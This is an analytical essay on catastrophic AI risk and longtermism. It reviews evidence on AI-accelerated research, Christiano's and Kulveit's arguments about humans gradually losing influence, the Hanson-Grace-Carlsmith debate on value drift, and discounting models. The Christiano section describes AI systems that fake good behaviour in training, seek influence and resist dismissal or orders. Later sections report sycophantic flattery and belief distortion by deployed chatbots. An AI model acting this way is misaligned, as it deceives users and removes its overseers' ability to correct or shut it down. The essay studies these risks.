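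This is the best evidence so far that the feedback loop has begun to matter, but it has serious weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR estimated a doubling overall, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence.

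Outsiders also can't check most of the work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know by how much. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump instead of a lasting change of pace.

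The pace of progress could double without the acceleration being self-sustaining. If every advance causes another half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which adds up to 2. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would therefore eventually double the pace and then stop adding to it. In general, a loop of strength x multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − x), so METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to strengths between about 0.2 and 0.7. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of just under 0.6 falls within that range. The true strength could be lower, because AI did not cause all of the acceleration, or higher, because recent gains may not have had their full effect yet.

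### Forecasts

METR's report greatly changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI.

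AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than *AI 2027* did, partly because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. The methods behind the new forecast, which include simple extrapolation, give dates from early 2027 to mid-2028. But METR's report influenced the forecast more than anything else did, so these methods provide less independent support than the same number of unrelated methods would. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

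Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They say some tentative extrapolations point to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that full automation within a few years should be taken seriously. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

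### Near dates and unmeasured limits

The argument passes the time test more easily than most of the earlier cases because many of the forecast dates are within two or three years, so people will soon find out if they are wrong.

The claim partly passes the theory test. The growth equation is sound; economists have used it for decades, and it gives a clear condition for acceleration. But credible estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Those estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so applying them to a laboratory run by AI is an extrapolation.

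Nobody has measured most of these limits. Computing power for experiments looks like the most serious one, because under the even split described above it alone would prevent a self-sustaining acceleration. Laboratories could do a lot to settle how serious the limits are by publishing how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labor. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and labor and compare the results, though they admit this would be expensive.

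People could also impose a limit. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. METR's data, which run to October, show no slowdown at Anthropic.

A limit may stop an acceleration too late to make it harmless. Growth that ended after a few years could still leave governments with a decade's worth of new capabilities to deal with. But even an intelligence explosion would not in itself be a catastrophe. Predicting a catastrophe requires further premises about what the resulting systems would do and whether people could control them. Chan and colleagues expect that an intelligence explosion could also bring medical cures forward by years or decades.

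## Gradual loss of human influence to AI

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that people are more likely to lose influence to AI a little at a time than through an intelligence explosion or a machine that seizes power overnight. Many of them would be getting richer as it happened, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

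### Goals that are easy to measure

Companies build AI largely by trial and error. Training tries out huge numbers of possible behaviors and keeps the ones that score well, which works for any goal with a quick, measurable result. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can test many messages and keep the ones that succeed. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Christiano expects AI to make easily measured goals much easier to reach and to help less with goals that are hard to measure.

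People would then rely on measures that stand in for what they want, and those measures would become less accurate over time. Police could reduce reported crime by discouraging reports. Companies could raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors would own shares in ever more valuable companies, but their advisers might mislead them about what their money was achieving.

In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people would at first notice these problems and choose better measures. As the economy grew more complicated, that job would become too hard for unaided humans, so they would give it to AI systems also selected for measurable results. A country that refused to do this would fall behind economically and militarily.

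The second half of his essay describes a "bang". Some AI systems might seek influence for its own sake, and they would behave well in training in order to be deployed. Testing for good behavior could then favor the systems best at faking it. If society came to depend on such systems, a war or a serious cyberattack might cause many of them to fail at once, and people could not recover. The ending could also be quieter, with a general giving an order and finding that the automated army ignores it.

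In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people couldn't simply reverse course. He compared AI systems to 100 billion new employees who do nearly all of the world's work. By then nobody else could do the work, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, published a detailed reply in 2021. He thought the claim was exceptional enough to need exceptional evidence, but he found only half a blog post by Christiano and one follow-up investigation. New technologies usually do more good than harm, and people tend to stop uses that prove harmful. Ngo considered the second tendency less reliable, but expected unprecedented harm to create unprecedented support for stopping it. He then challenged four premises of the argument.

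The first was that AI trained on simple measures could cause such harm. Ngo pointed out that a police department's AI could hide its failures only if it suppressed surveys and outwitted the people investigating it. That takes general reasoning over long periods, which he didn't expect from narrow systems. An AI capable of such reasoning should also be easier to train towards vague goals, as people are. If it deceived its makers anyway, the problem would be the familiar one of AI with the wrong goals and would have little to do with measurement.

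Ngo also doubted that existing pressures towards measurable goals were strong enough. He thought most governments, police forces and armies faced too little pressure to perform, and suggested that voters barely scrutinized laws. Large technology companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve, so competition did not force them to take reckless risks, and governments could punish them if they did.

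He was less sure about the third premise, that countries would have to keep up with their rivals. But he noted that military advantage might depend on a few key technologies, which a country could adopt without handing over the rest of its society. He also thought the United States seemed fairly unconcerned about falling behind China.

The last premise was that the economy would become too complicated for people to correct. Ngo expected automation to make the economy easier to understand, because officials would have more data and better tools for analyzing it. He also saw no reason why millions of systems pursuing different simple goals would all push society in the same direction, and thought their effects might mostly cancel out.

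### Christiano's answers

Christiano replied that the AI in his story understands the world well, and that he had never meant narrow systems. People do the trial and error when they choose among systems whose reasoning they can't follow. He also disagreed about China, and events have supported him. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, largely to stay ahead in AI.

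He didn't expect the simple goals to cancel out, because organizations that pursue measurable goals tend to be more successful and so come to control more resources. Ngo answered that this holds only when success depends on how things look, since a company that maximizes this year's revenue is more likely to go bankrupt than one that aims for sustainable revenue. Christiano replied that long-term survival and profit are measurable too.

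They disagreed mainly about what counts as a loss. Ngo wanted reasons to think the harms would outweigh the benefits. Christiano accepted that people might benefit enormously, but was concerned with their *relative* influence over the long run. Suppose AI systems direct 1% of the world's resources today and people direct the rest. If the resources directed by AI grow by 20% a year and those directed by people grow by 2%, the two are equal after 28 years, when people direct about 75% more than they did at the start. After 50 years, people direct 2.7 times as much as at the start, but less than 3% of the total.

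This arithmetic is alarming only if the AI systems are not working for people. Ngo remarked that someone could have written a similar warning about engines replacing human muscle, a change that gave people more control over their surroundings. Christiano answered that engines serve all long-term goals equally well, while automated reasoning may serve some goals much better than others.

A lot depends on whether people can detect that an AI is pursuing the wrong goal. Ngo distinguished the low-effort feedback used in training from the much more thorough checks that people can make after an AI is in use. Whole academic disciplines might spend years studying the most powerful systems, and an AI that never trained on those checks would have little opportunity to learn how to fool them. Christiano thought the gap between training and later checks would be smaller, since developers would try hard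 to train systems that pass the later checks. If training already covers tasks from one second to one month long, it spans a factor of more than a million in task length, and going from one month to two years adds only another factor of 24.

Ngo also asked why people couldn't keep working on the problem and replace faulty systems with better ones. Christiano said they might try and still fail, because change would be speeding up so much. He found it quite plausible that large investments in safety would come only five to ten years before a growth explosion.

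Ngo later added a note saying that he seemed to have misread the argument and no longer fully endorsed his criticism. He had become more sympathetic to the argument but did not accept its conclusion. Christiano said his story was probably unrealistic in many details and depended on what goals an AI will pursue in situations unlike its training, a question he had barely explored. He put the chance of getting good results there, if people really tried, between 25% and 75%.

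### *Gradual Disempowerment*

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues developed a broader version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which people could lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Their main claim is that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people's labor and cooperation, and that AI could remove this need. Being needed gives people influence beyond the more visible kind they have through votes and purchases.

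Companies pay workers because they can't operate without them, and make what people want because people have money to spend. If AI did most of the work, wages would become a small share of income. More of what companies produce would then serve other companies and their machines.

Culture has also depended on people to create it and pass it on. An idea that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas with each other could spread such an idea without being harmed by it, and much faster than people could.

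Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives citizens bargaining power. A government that could tax AI companies and use automated police would have less reason to listen to them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made the same point in 2025, calling the problem an "intelligence curse" by analogy with countries where oil wealth lets rulers neglect their people.

Kulveit and his coauthors argue that these changes would reinforce each other. For instance, AI companies could use their wealth to influence politics, while people in a culture shaped by AI might come to believe that they were losing nothing important. Humans could permanently lose their influence as a result, which Kulveit and his coauthors would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody had planned it.

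An obvious objection is that AI working faithfully for its users would also help them see the problem coming and organize against it, for example by voting to tax the new wealth and share it out. In a follow-up post, Kulveit compared such answers to a shell game, in which the difficulty keeps moving to wherever nobody is looking. People expect the state to correct the economy and voters to correct the state, but voters get their information from a culture that is also changing. This is a good reply to anyone who examines only one system at a time, but it doesn't prove that all the safeguards would fail together.

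The historical evidence is also mixed on how much people's influence depends on being needed. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Ngo noted that Britain ended its slave trade at considerable cost, although the enslaved people had little power to demand it. But horses lost nearly all of their economic value once engines could do their work. People are better placed than horses because they own the machines and can vote, so the argument depends on whether ownership and voting would still give them influence.

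### Evidence so far

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and praised bad ideas. OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the measured results looked good and the company went ahead. It withdrew the update within days. On a small scale, the episode bore out Christiano's claim that a model could score well on a measure of approval without being helpful, as well as Ngo's claim that people would notice and stop it.

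Less obvious harm may be harder to correct. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for cases where the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or writing personal messages for the user to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in discussions of relationships and other personal matters. They became more frequent over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion.

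The higher ratings are what we would expect if Christiano's argument is right, since training on approval would make the problem worse. But the study measured the potential for harm and had little data on what people did afterwards. Two of its authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it is not an independent check on that paper. The company whose product it examined helped produce it, which is the kind of thorough checking Ngo hoped for.

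The economic evidence is weaker still. Workers' share of American business income fell in late 2025 to its lowest level since records began in 1947. Kulveit's group predicts a fall, but the share has been falling since about 2000, so AI can't have caused most of the decline.

### Hanson on changing values

Robin Hanson accepts much of the forecast but questions why it should frighten anyone. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he expects AI to arrive through ordinary, lawful competition, with companies testing their systems because they bear the consequences of mistakes. AI systems might still slowly come to own more of the world's wealth if they were more patient or productive than people. They might also earn what economists call *agency rents*, the extra income a manager can take when the owner can't see what is going on. Humans could live comfortably and still "no longer be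 at the center of running our civilization."

Hanson adds that economists have found no evidence that agency rents grow with the gap in intelligence between manager and owner. This bears on Christiano's misled investors, though all of the evidence comes from humans managing for other humans. For sudden job losses, Hanson proposes insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets. This would protect people's incomes but would not restore their influence over decisions.

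In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, Hanson argues that people would lose control of the future even without AI. Human cultures vary enormously, and they have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy. He expects that pace to increase more than fifty-fold within about a century. If so, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, and some of us will live to come into conflict with them. He thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of this future, made vivid by programs like ChatGPT.

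The game designer Frank Lantz, in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, paraphrases three conversations in which Hanson defended this view. The conversations include the figures behind the forecast. The world economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the distant past, every 1,000 years until a few centuries ago, and every 15 years now. Another fifty-fold increase would mean a doubling time of less than four months. Both earlier jumps were larger, but two jumps are a very small sample for predicting a third.

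### Whether AI would make the change worse

Katja Grace, an AI researcher and the first of Hanson's three partners, replied that the kind of change matters. She said that people's practical values have varied a lot, but that more stable values lie beneath them, such as the enjoyment of life, and human biology may keep those in place. An AI might have nothing similar to keep its values stable. She imagined a future in which a number in a ledger grows and nothing else happens, with nobody there to experience anything, and she was confident that it would lack whatever she cares about.

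Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also expects AI to inherit many human values, because companies train it on human culture and customers will want it to behave like a person. If buyers cared whether their AI had experiences, companies would have a reason to make AI that has them. Grace doubted that buyers would think much about long-term ethics, and suggested that some might prefer a cook or chauffeur without experiences.

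In the third conversation, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought speed was the key factor. He suggested that people could accept a change of 1% per generation, even if it eventually led somewhere very strange, because they would have a chance to influence what came next. At fifty times that speed, about 40% would change within a single generation. If AI would be the main cause of such fast change, Hanson's own forecast gives a reason to worry about AI in particular.

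In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees with Hanson that values might drift a long way without AI. But he argues that if this drift would make the future worthless by our standards, we have a reason to control it more, not to relax about AI. He also thinks Hanson infers too quickly that because companies will train AI to fit into a human economy, it will have human-like values. Laws might not protect people either, if AI systems held most of the physical power.

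Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test because almost everyone is glad to have the values they ended up with, and even beings who wanted to maximize suffering would be. The better question is whether the Greeks would be glad after careful reflection. If Aristotle could come to see why slavery is wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning did much to change values, so he would have to say that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should still follow their example by not forcing our values on our descendants.

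This is the strongest reply to Hanson, although Carlsmith admits he still feels uneasy about trying to control what future people value. Hanson also has an argument that doesn't depend on the Greeks. He told Grace that stopping our descendants from choosing what they become would be neither feasible nor fair, and he makes the same argument in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). Preventing drift would require a world government powerful enough to block unwelcome changes everywhere, and he fears such a civilization would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay.

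A reader of Grace's post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* noted that making AI share present human values would not end drift, since societies containing such AI would keep changing, much faster than before. The reader suggested delaying large changes while people learn to judge which ones they want. Even a million years would be a short delay compared with the billion Hanson has in mind. Hanson doubts that waiting would help, because people mostly learn about new things by trying them. He is probably right about many technologies, but learning this way is safe only if people can undo what they try.

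### Limits that weaken as the change grows

None of these arguments does especially well on the time test. Christiano and Kulveit's group both describe a process that could start soon enough to matter, with present technology, but they don't say when it would become irreversible. That date depends heavily on how soon AI can do most kinds of work. If AI research accelerates as some forecasters expect, people might have only a few years to respond.

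The individual mechanisms have good theoretical support. Economists have long known that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it (Goodhart's law), and that owners struggle to supervise managers who know more than they do. There is much less support for the claim that many such failures would add up to a permanent, worldwide loss of human influence. Nobody has a model of this process with measured quantities, so no equation shows when it would continue and when it would stop, as the growth equation does for self-improving AI.

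Possible limiting factors include elections, property rights, liability law, competition and independent testing. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested another, which is that AI systems may have no more reason to unite against humans than clever people have to unite against everyone else. That would make a violent takeover much harder to organize, but it would do little to stop a gradual loss of influence, which can happen without coordination, as the replacement of horses by tractors did.

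The more serious weakness is that most of these limits depend on people having influence. Unlike a negative feedback, they could weaken as the change proceeds, because voters and owners who have already lost some control are less able to prevent further losses. Ngo's expectation that people will stop harmful uses is therefore much more reliable for the early stages than for the later ones.

That makes early signs especially valuable. The most useful ones compare a cheap measure with a more careful one, or check whether people can still reverse a decision:

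| Area | Sign that the process is under way | Sign that people are holding it in check |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages and other household income shrink as a share of output for many years as AI spreads | Household income keeps up with output, through wages, taxes or wide ownership of AI companies |
| Public services | Reported crime or complaints fall, but independent surveys find no improvement | Official figures and independent surveys agree |
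| Culture | Users prefer AI that misleads them, and companies keep training on those preferences | Companies correct for this, and outside researchers find fewer cases |
| Government | Officials stop responding to public opinion as they come to rely on AI for revenue and enforcement | Voters still change major policies, including policies on AI |
| Reversibility | An agency finds that an AI system is doing harm but can't operate without it | Agencies regularly switch systems off and manage without them |

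The last row is the most informative. Falling wages could have other causes, and people might hand over many decisions because they are happy with the results. If they can still take those decisions back, they have only delegated their influence. Governments and companies could check now whether they can do so by running practice shutdowns of AI systems, as hospitals test their backup generators.

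## Whether the distant future should count

If people permanently lost their influence to AI, most of those who would live with the result have not been born yet. The same is true of melting ice sheets and accumulating mutations. Under the time test, this distance has so far counted as a weakness in an argument, but the test combines the question of how far ahead people care, or ought to care, with the question of how far ahead anyone can foresee. Parents can care about their descendants in the year 2500 without knowing anything about their lives, and astronomers can predict an eclipse that year whether or not they care about it.

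### How much people care about later generations

Surveys suggest that people's concern drops quickly as events get further away in time. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, cites a 1996 study by Magnus Johannesson and Per-Olov Johansson in which people discounted lives saved 20 years later by 25% a year, and lives saved 100 years later by 8% a year. At those rates, saving one life now is worth as much as saving 87 in 20 years or 2,200 in a century. In another study that Baum cites, people thought humanity should plan mainly for the next 20 years or so.

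In American surveys that Maureen Cropper and colleagues published in 1994, the typical respondent treated one life saved now as equal to about 45 saved in a hundred years. But some people who chose to save lives now said they expected future societies to find other ways of saving people. This prediction about technology doesn't imply that later lives are worth less. In 2003, Shane Frederick showed that the answers also depend heavily on how researchers ask the question, and that several ways of asking produced no preference for present lives.

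Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber ran a more direct experiment in 2019. They asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought that the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. The share rose to about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three quarters when they added that survivors would build a very good future. This suggests that many people neglect the distant future because they haven't thought about it, rather than because they have decided it doesn't matter.

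### Discounting money and discounting lives

Discounting gives a future benefit or harm less weight the later it occurs. At a yearly rate d, a harm H that happens t years from now has a present value of

H / (1 + d)^t

Suppose a flood will do $1 trillion of damage in 200 years. Discounted at 1% a year, that damage has a present value of $137 billion. At 3%, it is $2.7 billion, so a government using the lower rate should be willing to pay 50 times as much to prevent the flood. If officials consider the two rates equally likely to be right, the average present value is about $70 billion, which is what a single rate of 1.34% would give. Over long periods, the lowest plausible rate has the most influence on the average.

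There are good reasons to discount future money. A government that expects $1 trillion of damage in 200 years could cover it by investing $2.7 billion today at 3% above inflation. Future people may also be richer, in which case an extra dollar would matter less to them. Neither reason shows that a death matters less because it happens later.

Economists call giving an outcome less weight only because it comes later *pure time preference*. In 1928, the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey wrote that it "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". Even low rates have strange results over long periods. At 3% a year, one death today outweighs 369 deaths 200 years from now. A Roman official who applied 1% a year in AD 26 could have accepted more than 400 million deaths in 2026 to prevent a single death in his own time.

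One defense of discounting future lives is that humanity might go extinct first, leaving nobody to harm. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics for the British government used a discount rate of 0.1% a year for this reason, which reduces the weight of a harm in 200 years by only 18%. This defense depends on a judgment about whether humanity will survive, so it belongs with the question of foresight.

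Partiality is a better defense of discounting, but it doesn't support a constant yearly rate well. Most people think it is acceptable to care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps it is also acceptable to care more about generations close to their own. But people born in 2226 and 2326 will be equally strangers to anyone alive now, and a 3% rate still makes the earlier group 19 times as important.

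The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that if all generations count equally and many more are still to come, each one might have to save an enormous share of its income for its successors. That is a good reason to limit how much the living must sacrifice, but a society can set that limit without pretending that later deaths are less bad.

### The longtermist argument

If later lives count equally, it matters how many there could be. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very distant future are a main concern, or the main one, in deciding what to do now. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that "what matters most (in expectation)" is to do what is best for the path our descendants follow over "the coming millions, billions, and trillions of years". ("In expectation" means weighting each outcome by its probability.) He reasons that humanity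 may last that long, which makes the expected value of its future "astronomically great", and that some present actions would shape that future in "not-ridiculously-small ways". His argument leaves aside moral considerations other than good and bad consequences.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, start from "just how early we are" in the history of civilization. Recorded history goes back 5,000 years. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, it has more than 200,000 years left, and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years. According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, they conclude that impact on the far future is "the most important feature of our actions today". They think this holds even if the far future begins only a hundred years from now.

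They start with a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years, with ten billion lives per century, which gives an expected 100 trillion future lives. Including space settlement and digital minds raises their figure to at least 10²⁴. They estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce the chance of extinction in the next century by about 1 in 2.2 million. That is roughly 200 million future lives for every $100, while the best charities working on present problems save about 0.025 lives for the same amount.

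The comparison depends almost entirely on the larger population. With 100 trillion future lives, the same spending would save about 0.018 lives per $100, slightly fewer than the charities would. Neither figure counts people alive today whom better health systems would protect. The argument is therefore much less secure if humanity stays on Earth than if it spreads through the galaxy.

Counting billions of unborn people as a loss also requires a moral premise beyond equal concern for later people, namely that creating additional happy people is good. Someone who wants to make people happy but sees no value in creating more of them can reject that premise. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people could also improve the far future by influencing how advanced AI develops. That might prevent many bad lives, which should matter even to people who see no value in creating happy lives.

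They move from what would be best to what people ought to do only for actions that require relatively little personal sacrifice and violate no serious moral constraint. This limit would exclude the forced sterilizations that fear of overpopulation encouraged. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, also note that the standard case for longtermism covers a small set of risks and decisions, so longtermism could be right without changing most choices.

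### Near-term reasons to prevent catastrophe

Seth Baum accepts the longtermist argument but thinks people can usually justify preventing catastrophes without it. Nearly all the catastrophes he lists, including pandemics, nuclear war and accidents with new technology, could happen soon, so anyone who cares about the next few decades has a reason to prevent them. Many precautions also have unrelated benefits. Efficient buildings save money, and the health services that would fight an extreme pandemic also fight ordinary ones. Baum concludes that people could probably remove a large majority of the total risk for reasons like these, though he gives no calculation and asks other researchers to attempt one.

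He allows several exceptions. A few dangers lie wholly in the far future, such as the brightening of the Sun. Some precautions demand such large sacrifices that only far-future benefits might justify them. His examples include giving up whole technologies, permanently blockading islands such as Japan to keep out disease, and immediate nuclear disarmament, if it led to more small wars. He also admits that near-term benefits may not persuade people when a catastrophe is several decades or centuries away.

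When changes are slow or compounding, people can't avoid deciding how much later generations count. Preventing a pandemic has some immediate value because one could start next year, but melting ice sheets will do most of their damage after everyone now alive has died. Cleaner air is a good reason for a self-interested voter to close coal plants, but it may not be enough to justify ending carbon emissions altogether.

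### How accuracy falls with distance

Forecasts generally get worse as they reach further ahead. Tarsney reviews the thin evidence on this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. In Philip Tetlock's best-known study of political and economic experts, published in 2005, accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts five years ahead, though Tarsney notes that it stayed significantly above chance. A 2013 study by Shannon Fye and colleagues found statistical evidence that long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser looked for forecasts covering at least ten years and found many too vague to score. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts for more than a century ahead.

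Experts do better on subjects that change slowly. In 2023, Tetlock and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which national borders would move over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons even over long periods, but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage in the short run. These results are encouraging for some forecasts spanning decades, but the flood in the discounting example is 200 years away.

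Some physical processes remain predictable for far longer. Astronomers can predict the dates of eclipses centuries ahead, because eclipses depend almost entirely on a few well-understood forces that people are unlikely to change. About half of any plutonium-239 in nuclear waste will still be there in 24,000 years. Each atom decays at random, but a lump of plutonium contains so many that the average rate of decay is very steady.

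How fast errors grow also matters. Small errors in a weather forecast double within a few days, which makes detailed forecasts useless after about two weeks. The planets' motion is also chaotic, but errors in predicting it grow far more slowly. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would grow tenfold every ten million years and match the distance to the Sun after a hundred million. In any system where errors keep doubling, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast only by the time an error takes to double ten times.

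Societies have few of these advantages, because people invent things, copy each other and react to forecasts. Most long-range warnings, including those about global warming and harmful mutations, involve both a fairly predictable process and an unpredictable human response.

Predicting the far future is also easier than improving it. Tarsney points out that anyone can bury a corrosion-resistant object and be reasonably confident that it will still be there in a million years. It is harder to find a lasting effect that also matters.

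### Tarsney's model of cancelled effects

An action's effects may fade until only its near-term results matter. Greaves and MacAskill call this "washing out" and once considered it the strongest objection to their view, according to the forum post *the case for strong longtermism june 2021 update*. Tarsney built a model to test this objection.

He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Health programs in poor countries would provide 10,000 years of healthy life, which he uses as his unit of value. Alternatively, research on preventing pandemics would raise the chance that civilization exists in a thousand years by a tiny amount, p. That advantage lasts until a later event cancels it. For example, another catastrophe might destroy civilization anyway, or a new intelligent species might have replaced humans if they had died out. If cancelling events happen at a yearly rate r, and civilization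 produces v(t) units of value in year t, the research is worth

p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

where t counts from a thousand years after the grant. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the effect by year t. It works like a discount rate of r, but the reason for the lower weight is uncertainty about the effect, not lack of concern for the people.

To estimate p, Tarsney supposes that if humanity spent a thousand years working only on its own survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this estimate much too pessimistic and uses it to make the test hard for longtermism. He also assumes that life on Earth will continue to produce about as much value as it does now, which he puts at 600,000 units a year.

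If people never leave the Earth, the formula comes to roughly p × v / r. The research then beats the health programs only if cancelling events happen less than once in 83 million years. In Tarsney's other version, people begin settling the stars a thousand years from now and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. They fill an expanding sphere, so the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. In that case, once in 7,400 years is rare enough. The table gives the value of the research when the health programs are worth 1:

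| Average time between cancelling events | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The thresholds also depend on how much value people eventually produce and how fast they settle space. If p is 10⁻¹⁰ and people on Earth eventually produce a hundred times as much value as now, the Earth-bound threshold falls from 83 million years to about 170 years. David Thorstad changes the speed of settlement. If colonists took a thousand years to fill each planet before moving five light-years to the next, the threshold for the space version would rise from 7,400 years to about 69,000 years.

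Nobody knows which row of the table is right, but an average over the rows favors the research. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that people will settle the stars and, if they do, one chance in a thousand that cancelling events will be as rare as once in a million years. A one-in-a-million chance of 47 million units is worth 47 units on average, far more than the health programs are.

Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it comes from a scenario that someone with those beliefs considers almost certainly false. Philosophers call this reliance on tiny chances of enormous gains *fanaticism*. Tarsney thinks less cautious assumptions would make the probabilities much larger, and concludes that the problem of foresight is serious but not fatal to longtermism. Thornley reports that Greaves and MacAskill see fanaticism as one of the most pressing objections to longtermism, but reply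 that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences.

The model also assumes that the research does more good than harm. Tarsney notes that p could be negative, for example if a laboratory studying dangerous viruses released one. Everything else in the formula multiplies p, so getting p's sign wrong would mean mistaking an enormous harm for an enormous benefit.

### Thorstad on cumulative and background risk

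Many estimates of the value of preventing extinction assume that avoiding one danger secures the whole future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that this assumption makes the estimates far too large. An existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential) could happen in any century. If the risk is r per century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n. At 20%, which is close to several published estimates for this century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is about 11%. Most of this *cumulative risk* depends on later generations, and people today mainly influence the risk in their own century.

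His best example starts from a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered a $250 billion program that would reduce the risk of extinction from biological disasters by 1% of its original level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which makes 10¹⁶ years of life. One of their estimates puts the biological risk at up to 2% per century, and the program then costs

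$250 billion / (10¹⁶ × 2% × 1%) = 12.5 cents per year of life

This leaves out *background risk*, the danger from everything the program doesn't address. If the total risk is 20% per century and humanity escapes a biological disaster, it will probably die out in some other catastrophe within a few centuries, and the cost rises to $50 per year of life saved. That still assumes the program reduces biological risk in every future century. If it works only in this one, it saves about a billion years of life at $250 each. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health programs is about $100 per year of life.

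*High risk, low reward* argues more generally that raising the estimate of danger doesn't make the same proportional reduction in risk more valuable, because it also shortens the future that people would save. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century and people cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%. Surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life on average, including this one, so two more percentage points of survival are worth a tenth of a century. If the risk were 2% instead, cutting it by a tenth would add only 0.2 percentage points, but survival would be worth 50 centuries, so the gain would again be a tenth of a century.

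With ten billion people alive, a tenth of a century is still 100 billion years of life. Thorstad's argument weakens the claim that preventing extinction is vastly more important than anything else, but it leaves strong ordinary reasons to prevent it.

The main reply is that humanity is living through a *time of perils*, in which the danger is high now but will fall if people survive long enough. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.1% per century, the same one-tenth reduction in risk gains 16 centuries, but the gain falls back to a tenth of a century if the period lasts 50 centuries.

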